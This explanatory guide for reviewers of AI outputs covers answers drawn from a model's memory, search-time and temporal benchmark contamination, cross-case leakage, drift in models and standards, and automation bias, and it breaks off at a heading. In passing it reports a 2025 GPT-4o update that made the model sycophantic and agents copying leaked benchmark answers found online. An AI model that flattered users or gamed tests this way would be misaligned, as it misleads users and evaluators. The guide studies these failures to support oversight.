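An output can agree with the source it was given without being based on it. If a reviewer gives an AI tool the report of a famous drug trial and asks whether the drug worked, the right answer may come from the report or from the model's training text, and it would look the same either way. The difference matters when the tool gets a report that is new or that conflicts with the training text.

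Outside information can get into an output or a test in four ways. It can also reach reviewers, who may see the AI's answer before forming their own view.

| Route | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory instead of the supplied document | A familiar detail that the document lacks | Remove the evidence, then alter it, and see whether the answer changes |
| The model met the test's answers in training or finds them online | Higher scores on public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty | Use unpublished questions and read the search log |
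| Later information enters a judgment dated earlier | Events, names or figures from after the date | Compare the evidence with copies saved at the time |
| Material from another case appears in the output | A name or number absent from the case file | Search the case file for every name and identifier |

### Answers from memory

A document on a familiar subject can lead a model to add what it already associates with that subject. C3, the unsupported claim that the exercise programme works by improving balance, may be an example.

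*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) used a removal and alteration test to distinguish answers based on the supplied text from answers based on memory. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 classified each of 250 cancer trials as either "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it had met its main goal. They first received the title and abstract, then the title alone, then only the DOI. They then received an abstract with the reported outcome reversed, first without the trial's real DOI and then with it.

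| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| DOI only | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Title and abstract, outcome reversed | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The same altered text with the real DOI | 0.95 to 0.99 |

Because 58.4% of the trials were positive, a model that always answered "positive" would score 0.584 on the first three rows. In the last two rows, the correct answer is the reverse of the trial's actual result. A model that had memorized every result and ignored the text would have scored near zero on those two rows, so the models were clearly using the abstracts.

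The result for titles is harder to interpret. Windisch had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles to reverse the outcomes, so only a few titles state the trial's outcome. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" for all the others would score about 0.61. The models did much better, perhaps because they recognized well-known trials, or because the disease and treatment in a title help predict the outcome.

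The DOI result is weak evidence that the models remember the trials. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.69, which includes the baseline. GPT-5.2's interval, 0.61 to 0.73, is above the baseline, but a DOI can reveal the journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch suggests swapping DOIs between trials to test whether models recognize the individual trial.

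The test also doesn't show what the models would do if they could answer that the evidence is missing. The instructions allowed only two answers, so a model given only a title had to guess. The altered abstracts also stated the false outcome plainly, whereas real documents are often incomplete or mention the surprising result only once, in a table.

Other researchers have also found models relying on memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, first asked each model the same question in several wordings to establish its answer from memory. They then supplied passages that agreed with that answer or contradicted it, and told the model to answer from the passage alone. The version of GPT-5.2 that Windisch tested scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its original answer with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed. But when models only had to copy a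 sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference.

That last result may reconcile the two studies. Deciding whether an abstract reports success is close to copying, because the abstract usually says so. Sun and colleagues also chose facts on which the models gave consistent answers, while the DOI scores suggest that the models had memorized few of the trial outcomes. Reviewers should therefore worry most about a model relying on memory when a document needs interpretation and covers a subject the model has learned well.

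Telling a model to use only a given passage, or only its own knowledge, prevents leakage less well than one might hope. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it.

Memory can also lead an AI checker to judge whether an output is true when it was asked whether the output is faithful to its source. In one case, GPT-4o graded an answer that accurately repeated a passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

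A reviewer can run a small version of the removal and alteration test on the exercise output. To test removal, the reviewer starts a new conversation without the trial report and asks how exercise programmes prevent falls. If the answer is again "by improving balance", the model didn't need the report to write C3. To test alteration, the reviewer swaps the two groups' results in the report, so that 40 people fell in the exercise group and 30 in the other. The swap has to cover the abstract, tables and conclusions, or the model may find the original numbers elsewhere in the report. If the new output still states that the programme cut falls by 25%, that claim did not come from the altered text.

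Reviewers should run each version several times. They should clearly label the altered report and keep it out of the case file, where somebody might mistake it for evidence.

### Tests whose answers the model can find

A model may have been trained on a published test's questions. In practice, reviewers can check for this by comparing its scores on the public questions with its scores on new questions of similar difficulty.

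Agents that search the web during a test can also retrieve a page containing a question and its answer, and copy the answer instead of working it out. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. On the three tests they studied, agents found the answers to about 3% of questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site.

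Blocking one site leaves many others, because people also post test questions on forums, flashcard sites and exam-preparation pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical tests and looked for three types of leakage:

| Type | What the agent finds | How the researchers detected it |
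|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Links to pages about the test, such as its dataset page | They matched web addresses against a list of sites and keywords |
| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | They measured the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question and its answer together | A model judge looked for the exact question paired with the correct answer |

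On 160 questions that people had also labeled, the judge found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms. Address matching is cruder and probably flags many harmless pages, because its list includes words such as "quiz" and "test".

The agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a test built from Indian medical entrance exams, but to only 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, its accuracy rose from 19% at the step where it found the leaked answer to 79% at the next step. Some of that increase may be artificial, because steps where the agent had not yet answered counted as wrong. Finding the question without its answer did not consistently help.

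Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The 4% figure comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on those where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%), a comparison that assumes both sets were equally hard. The detector found explicit answers for only three questions, which could add about two points at most, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

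The commercial agent Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. This exposure rate is a poor measure of how much the agent gained. Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so search of any kind added only two points. The same exposure could raise scores far more on a harder test.

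A restricted search tool isn't necessarily safer. Valyu Deep Research, which relies partly on curated sources, had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate on PubMedQA was at least 65%, because it searches the PubMed database and the questions come from articles there. A team that writes its own questions from published articles could have the same problem, even if nobody has posted the questions.

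The best defence is to write questions from unpublished material, keep the answers offline, and turn off web search unless the test is about searching. If the questions and answers stay private, the team can reuse them to compare a tool's performance over time. If the agent needs the web, the reviewer should ask for its full search log, including every query and the pages it opened, in order. Wang and colleagues note that commercial agents often return only a summary and a list of links, which makes leaks hard to find. A tool that keeps no log is a poor choice for this kind of test.

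### Searching to confirm a guess

An agent can also score well on a search test because it already knows or guesses the answer and uses the web to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The average across six models was 26.1%.

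The researchers then restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The average fell to 6.2%, so the agents did worse with an unhelpful search tool than with none. The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning, not from a page it had read. When an agent retrieved supporting evidence, it used that evidence less than a third of the time.

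*LiveBrowseComp* treats the fall to 6.2% as a failure, arguing that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing. A reviewer might instead think the agent is right to drop a remembered answer it can't support, as a careful person would. Dropping the answer is a fault only if the agent then adopts a wrong one from a misleading page, and the scores don't separate the two cases. Reviewers can learn more from where the agent's queries came from. If the log shows the agent searching for a particular answer before any page has mentioned it, the answer came from memory, and the cited page may be just the first one that contained it.

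To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, a drop of 14 to 36 points for each model. People solved about 30% of the questions in either set, which suggests that the new questions weren't simply harder.

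The ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 by almost 17 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by about four on the new questions. A team choosing a research tool for recent or obscure subjects should therefore test it on recent, obscure questions. Such questions don't stay new for long, and anyone can download this set from Hugging Face.

### Later information in an earlier judgment

Some tasks require an AI to judge a past situation using only what people could have known then. It might assess whether a hospital acted reasonably in 2022, or "forecast" an event that has already happened so that researchers can score the forecast immediately. If later information leaks into these judgments, they look better than they are.

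The obvious safeguard is a search engine's date filter, but it works badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 forecasting questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The information got in through several gaps:

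- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023.
- **Related stories.** A 2016 article had a box mentioning a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered a question about whether there would be one before 2024.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling absences.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, so a reader could tell that none had started by 2024.

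Search rankings may leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that an old article may rank highly because of something that happened after its publication. Its position could then hint at the later event, even if the article is unchanged and correctly dated.

These leaks can make a forecaster look much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions chosen because at least one page gave away the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only clean pages and 0.108 when it saw the pages with the strongest leaks. The average effect would be smaller across all questions, including those without leaks.

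In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results for open prediction-market questions in September 2026, then repeated some of the searches on the same services after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters on, the repeated searches returned results that practically stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of 60 questions, depending on the service. The saved results did so for 10%, mostly because the outcome was already public or the model judging the results had made a mistake. Only 37% of the saved documents had a date, and about 7% of those dates were later than the retrieval date.

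The retrieval date is therefore safer to rely on than the date printed on a page. A team that expects a later review of its decisions should save copies of its sources at the time of each decision. For an older decision, the reviewer can look for archived copies from before the decision date and read them in full, including sidebars.

Hindsight can still enter a test when researchers choose its material afterwards. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) assembled dated sources for 11 moments in the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026. The models' training had ended before the conflict started, and for each moment they were given only news that was already public. But the researchers picked the moments afterwards, partly by asking people in the region which events they remembered best. That choice could hint at which events turned out to matter.

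Dated sources also can't help if the model remembers the outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what they could have known before January 2023. They still did better on questions whose outcomes they could have seen in training than on questions about later events, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events after both cutoffs. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since at least 98% of it contained no explicit reference to later events. A reviewer who needs a judgment free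 of hindsight should use a model whose training data ended before the date in question.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences. It uses only questions that were still open at the model's stated training cutoff, and sets the search date where the model can't change it. A second model, which doesn't see the question, screens every search result for later information. An audit found later information in 1.37% of the results that remained, but each attempt at a question could draw on up to 20 results. If leaks were independent, about one in four attempts that used all 20 would include a leak, although it might not give away the answer.

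### Material from another case

An output about one person can contain details about somebody else. This can happen when a legal tool searches a folder that holds several clients' files, or when a clinician pastes a new patient's notes into an old conversation. The details might also come from training text. Windisch cites research in which targeted questions got models to reproduce passages they had been trained on, though this doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

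Leaked information breaches confidentiality and distorts the review. If a summary of one woman's care records includes another patient's falls, her need for care looks better documented than it is.

To check for details leaked from another case, the reviewer lists every name, date of birth, address, case number and unusual amount in the output, then searches the case file for each one. The search should cover other forms of the same item, such as initials or a different date format. An item missing from the file may have come from another case, but the model may also have invented it, taken it from a public source or calculated it from figures in the file. Someone with permission to search the other files can often tell whether it came from one of them. The reviewer shouldn't paste the item into a public search engine or another chatbot, because that could spread confidential information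 further.

This search can't catch material from another file if it has no identifiers, such as another client's legal argument or another patient's symptoms. The reviewer can find that only by tracing each claim to a passage in the right file. A team can also test the tool before using it on real cases by putting a made-up name and case number in one dummy file and asking questions about another. If the made-up details appear in an answer, the tool is leaking information between files.

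## Finding drift in models, texts, sources and reviewing standards

A verdict can be right on the day a reviewer gives it and wrong a few months later. The model may have changed, or the text, the source or the reviewers' own standard. Each calls for its own check:

| What changes | Check | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its settings | Rerun a fixed set of questions and record the version and settings | Problems that the questions don't trigger |
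| A text that passes through many rewrites | Compare the latest version with the original source | Which rewrite introduced an error |
| A source page | Keep a dated copy and compare it with the live page | Anything that changed before the first copy |
| The reviewers' standard | Mix previously judged items into new batches | Whether the old standard or the new one is better |

### The model and its settings

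A fixed test set is a list of questions with known answers that a team gives a system on a schedule. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same questions. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

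The saved answers suggest that GPT-4's scores fell because it stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, not because it had become worse at arithmetic. In March it followed the instruction, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four characters, and it nearly always called the number composite (not prime). Without the instruction, its accuracy fell only from 60% to 51%.

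The June version got nearly all the composite numbers right but only about 2% of the primes. A test set of only primes would have shown a collapse in accuracy, while a set of only composites would have shown almost no errors. A fixed test set therefore needs questions with different correct answers, and the team should save the outputs as well as the scores.

Drift also depends on the task. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. Chen and colleagues report that it found mostly small shifts, below 5%.

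Chen and colleagues compared dated versions, but a system can also change while its name stays the same. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The blogger Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT model had already had five major updates since its launch. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and that its testers had instructions about tone and style but none explicitly about sycophancy. A set of plain factual questions would probably have missed it too, so it helps to include some questions in which the user states a false belief.

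Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. In August 2025 a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which degraded the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the affected share at 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a 200-question test would contain one or two affected answers, too few to notice. The share also varied by service, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's, so a team should run its test through the service its users rely on.

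Three changes in March and April 2026 show how much the settings matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

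The API, which developers use to connect to the model directly, was unaffected. A team that tested through the API would have recorded the same model name and similar scores while its staff got worse answers in Claude Code. Even a team that tested in Claude Code would have missed the deletion bug if it asked each question in a new session.

Anthropic's own tests also missed problems. Several weeks of testing found no harm from the instruction about length, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, which would be about six answers on a 200-question set. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints nine days before Anthropic published its findings. A team should log complaints from its own users, although Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

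For each run of the test, the team should record the date, model version, product or API, reasoning setting, instructions, any tools and documents, and the full answers. It makes sense to run the set several times on each date to allow for variation between runs. The team should keep the questions private and, if it adds more later, keep reporting the score on the original ones separately.

### Texts that pass through many rewrites

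Suppose an AI rewrites the finding that the exercise programme "may help prevent falls" as "can help prevent falls", then "helps prevent falls", then "prevents falls". A reviewer who compares each version with the one before might accept every change, but the last version no longer expresses the researchers' uncertainty. The reviewer needs to compare that version with the trial report.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five models paraphrase sentences up to five times in a row. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one rewrite, and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite and the rates then leveled off, so someone who compared only the fourth and fifth versions could easily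 conclude that the text was stable.

These rates are more reliable than the judgment on any single sentence. When 129 people judged which of two texts sounded more certain, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The judging model matched the average human rating better than a typical person did. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases more balanced in single rewrites of scientific findings, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed how certain the finding sounded.

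Facts can drift as well. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage.

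Stricter instructions and less randomness reduced the factual errors. However, Belem and colleagues found that models distorted the certainty of claims more often when randomness was set to zero, so a setting that reduces factual errors may not help preserve hedges.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tested repeated editing, which resembles much office work, and found that leading models corrupted a quarter of a document's content over 20 interactions. Its method needs no answer key. A model makes an edit and then reverses it in a separate session. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Ten of these round trips make up the 20 interactions. The scoring software compares content instead of wording, so 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg count as the same.

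Average scores fell gradually, but individual documents usually failed suddenly. For the three leading models, 81% to 86% of the damage came from round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100, so a few clean edits are weak evidence that the next one will be safe. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two interactions, but after 20, GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64. The leading models also did more damage by altering content than by deleting it, so a reviewer who only checks for missing entries would miss most of the damage.

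Working with shorter documents helped. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files raised its score from 72 to 78. Giving models tools to edit files and run code did not help, though the setup was basic.

The 25% figure may not apply to ordinary editing, because the method works only for edits that a model can undo. Results also varied by type of document, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. OpenAI's models improved from 15 to 72 in 16 months, so later ones may do better.

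Comparing each version with the one before it can still show where an error came in. Hirsch and colleagues traced research agents' errors this way, but their check assumes that each agent's input is accurate, so an agent that faithfully copies a false note passes. A reviewer should first compare the final text with the original sources, and go back through the drafts only if something is wrong. If an error persists once it appears, the reviewer can start with the middle draft and halve the range each time, which finds where the error began among 16 rewrites in four comparisons.

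### Sources that change

A web page can change after a reviewer has checked it. For example, the metadata for Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives a publication date of April 23, 2026 and a modification date of October 18. The dates don't show what changed, and it may have been only the layout. Someone who cited the page in May would need a copy from May to find out.

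The reviewer should therefore save the page when giving the verdict, and note the date, the address and any version number. A link to a public archive is also useful, but it doesn't replace the saved copy. At the next review, software can mark the differences between the saved copy and the live page. Advertisements and lists of related stories change often, so the reviewer mainly needs to check the passage that supports the claim and the text around it.

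If that passage has changed, the old verdict still holds for the earlier version. Suppose the hospital corrects its trial report to show that 33 people in the exercise group fell instead of 30, which lowers the relative reduction from 25% to 17.5%. An output that gave 25% before the correction matched its source, but a reader today needs the new figure. The reviewer should keep the first verdict with its date and add a second one for the corrected report.

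### The reviewers' standard

Reviewers' standards can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine people who use language models at work graded lists of names that a model had taken from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns. One participant showed a related problem, twice failing an output to be consistent with earlier grades without believing that it was bad.

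Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". It can be an improvement, since people often can't describe a mistake until they have seen it. But it makes early and late verdicts hard to compare, so the researchers suggest reassessing earlier outputs after changing the criteria, as teachers do when they change a marking scheme. The study covered nine people and one task. It shows that standards can shift within a session, but not how far they move over months.

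Automated graders have a similar problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 17 combinations of judging model and prompt on the same 100 records of agents' work. Agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across the combinations. A team that changes its grader or edits the grader's prompt could therefore measure a different error rate on the same outputs, so it should record the grader's version and prompt along with the model's.

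To detect a shift in reviewing standards, a team can mix items it judged months ago into each new batch without marking them. Suppose it adds 20 old items a month for five months. Of the 100 items, 90 get the same verdict as before, 9 go from pass to fail, and 1 goes from fail to pass. The exact version of McNemar's test, also used for paired summaries in the section on bias, gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the reviewers have probably become stricter.

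The old items should include borderline cases, because a shift is unlikely to show on obvious ones. The team should rotate the items, since reviewers may remember them, and use the full evidence to settle the original verdicts. In the study of agents' work, three people agreed closely with each other (0.88), but they had seen only a description of the expected result. Their verdicts differed 18 times from those of a program that could compare the work with the actual expected results. A further check supported the program's verdict in 16 of those cases and the people's in none.

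### A control chart for the error rate

A control chart shows whether this month's error rate is higher than ordinary variation would explain. Suppose reviewers check 200 randomly chosen claims a month and usually find errors in 4% of them, or eight claims. The standard deviation of the monthly rate, called sigma, and the usual upper limit are:

σ = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 0.0139

Upper limit = 0.04 + 3 × 0.0139 = 0.082, or 8.2%

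That is 16.3 errors in 200 claims, so the alarm goes off at 17. If nothing has changed, about three months in every thousand will have a false alarm.

The price of so few false alarms is that the chart misses moderate changes. If the true rate rises to 6%, half as many errors again, the team should expect 12 errors a month. It will find 17 or more only about one month in ten. Counting more claims together brings the limit closer to 4%:

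| Claims counted together | Upper limit | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one month) | 8.2% | 17 | 9% |
| 600 (three months) | 6.4% | 39 | 33% |
| 1,200 (six months) | 5.7% | 69 | 66% |
| 2,000 (ten months) | 5.3% | 107 | 90% |

A team that can check 2,000 claims in one month gets the 90% chance that month. A team that checks 200 a month needs ten months, but adding up the results still helps, because ten separate monthly checks would have only a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm. The monthly chart remains useful for sudden jumps, since a rise to 12% would set it off about 95% of the time in the first month. It makes sense to keep both a monthly count and a running total.

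The chart has no alarm for too few errors, because 4% minus three sigma is below zero. But if the true rate were still 4%, a month with no errors would happen only about three times in 10,000. More likely, the model has improved or reviewers have stopped looking closely, so an error-free month is worth a separate check.

Ten wrong claims from one bad source can set off the alarm without any general decline. The team also has to choose claims the same way every month, since a switch from random claims to the most consequential ones could change the error rate. It needs several months of data to set the usual rate, because eight errors in 200 claims are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%.

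### Telling the causes apart

An alarm can mean that the model got worse, the work got harder or the reviewers got stricter. If people grade the answers, rerunning the fixed test set can't settle which, because stricter reviewers would fail more of those answers too. The team should mix the saved answers from the earlier run with the new ones, hide the dates, and have the same reviewers judge them all.

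Suppose the error rate in everyday work has risen from 4% to 6%, and reviewers originally found errors in 4% of the saved answers. The simplest patterns would be:

| Saved answers, judged again | New answers to the same questions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4% wrong | 6% wrong | The model or its settings |
| 6% wrong | 6% wrong | Stricter reviewers |
| 4% wrong | 4% wrong | Harder inputs, or a fault that the test doesn't trigger |

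Real results will be less clear, partly because two causes can operate at once. On 200 questions, the difference between 4% and 6% is only four answers, so a team needs more questions or several runs to tell these patterns apart.

To check for harder inputs, the team can sort its everyday work by type. Suppose the AI makes errors in 2% of claims about short documents and 10% of claims about long ones. If three quarters of the claims concern short documents, the overall error rate is 4%. If that share falls to half, the overall rate rises to 6%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged. The team should therefore compare each type's error rate with its earlier rate before concluding that the model has become less accurate.

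A team that can choose when to adopt an update can avoid much of this investigation. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that first tests a change on a fixed test set, then gives it a small share of live work, such as 10%, while the old version handles the rest. If the system assigns work at random and reviewers don't know which version produced an output, harder inputs and stricter reviewing should affect both versions about equally. The figures in the paper's worked example are illustrative, so they aren't evidence of how well the system performs.

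When an AI searches the web, a change in its sources can also look like a change in the model. To tell the two apart, the team can run the fixed questions once with saved documents and once with live search. If only the live-search answers get worse, the pages or the search tool are the first things to check.

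## Keeping reviewers from approving what they have not checked

These checks fail if a reviewer approves claims without doing them. A reviewer who skims the exercise output, finds it plausible and marks C2 "supported" leaves the same mark as one who compared it with the trial report. Many organizations rely on a person to catch an AI tool's mistakes, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that people aren't always effective or consistent reviewers of AI content. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny.

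### Most references stay unopened

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions didn't mention references, and the students rarely used them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5. The group was very small and the systems date from July 2025, so the exact rates mean little.

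A larger experiment found that some people check almost every AI answer and others check almost none. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. A button on each page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every question, and 63 never opened one. The participants knew about the extension, so people may check less when they aren't being recorded.

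Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether participants opened other pages, so they weren't focusing their checks on the answers that needed them. People who generally trusted chatbots more opened fewer pages. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot wrote warmly and used emojis.

Even among the people who checked, the chatbot's own sources made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. Opening more non-AI pages didn't make people reliably more accurate, probably partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions that search results tend to answer misleadingly. But the result also shows why a record of opened pages is weak evidence of a good review.

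### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Learning about AI's mistakes doesn't necessarily enable people to catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

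Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group. Only half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the effect in those cases was probably larger than the average difference.

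The trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. The comparison group had good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of medical studies, points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat without preventing the problem.

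Other studies do compare bad advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten readers of breast scans in the UK's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers who use software to flag doubtful claims may check the unflagged claims less carefully.

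These results may have little to do with machines, because anyone who takes advice will do worse when the advice is wrong. An experiment that Sánchez cites gives some support for this. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. So the physicians' result may show ordinary reliance on an adviser, and "automation bias" may be a misleading name for it. If so, a reviewer needs protection from a colleague's mistaken verdict as much as from an AI's.

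### Persuasive explanations and the order of viewing

Many AI tools explain their answers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations make mistakes easier to spot. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. In the study, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI gave the right answer for ten photographs and the wrong one for two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an aid such as a written explanation from a language model.

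| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | -14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | -21.1 points |

The explanations raised average accuracy because the AI was right on five photographs for every one it got wrong. At the rates in the table, people would have done worse with explanations than alone if the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time. For a reviewer whose job is to find wrong answers, the last column matters more than the average.

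The people who followed the AI most closely had been less accurate before seeing its advice, at 65.8% versus 72.5% for the others. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says the people who could benefit most are often the most easily misled.

Xu and colleagues also had 153 primary care physicians diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. That conclusion needs caution because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. But medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians, so expertise probably helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports Xu's view that experts can test an explanation against what they already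 know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

Half of the participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Everyone then made a second decision, with the AI's answer hidden from those who had seen it first. Final accuracy did not differ measurably between the two orders for either laypeople or physicians.

The order seemed to affect deference more. The researchers called people deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 points higher on average, a difference that could be chance. Among physicians who saw a language model's explanations, the share was 19 points higher. But each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who would have misdiagnosed those photographs anyway also counted as deferential.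 The result is a reason to judge before seeing the AI's answer, but it doesn't prove that doing so catches more errors.

### The CSIRO experiment

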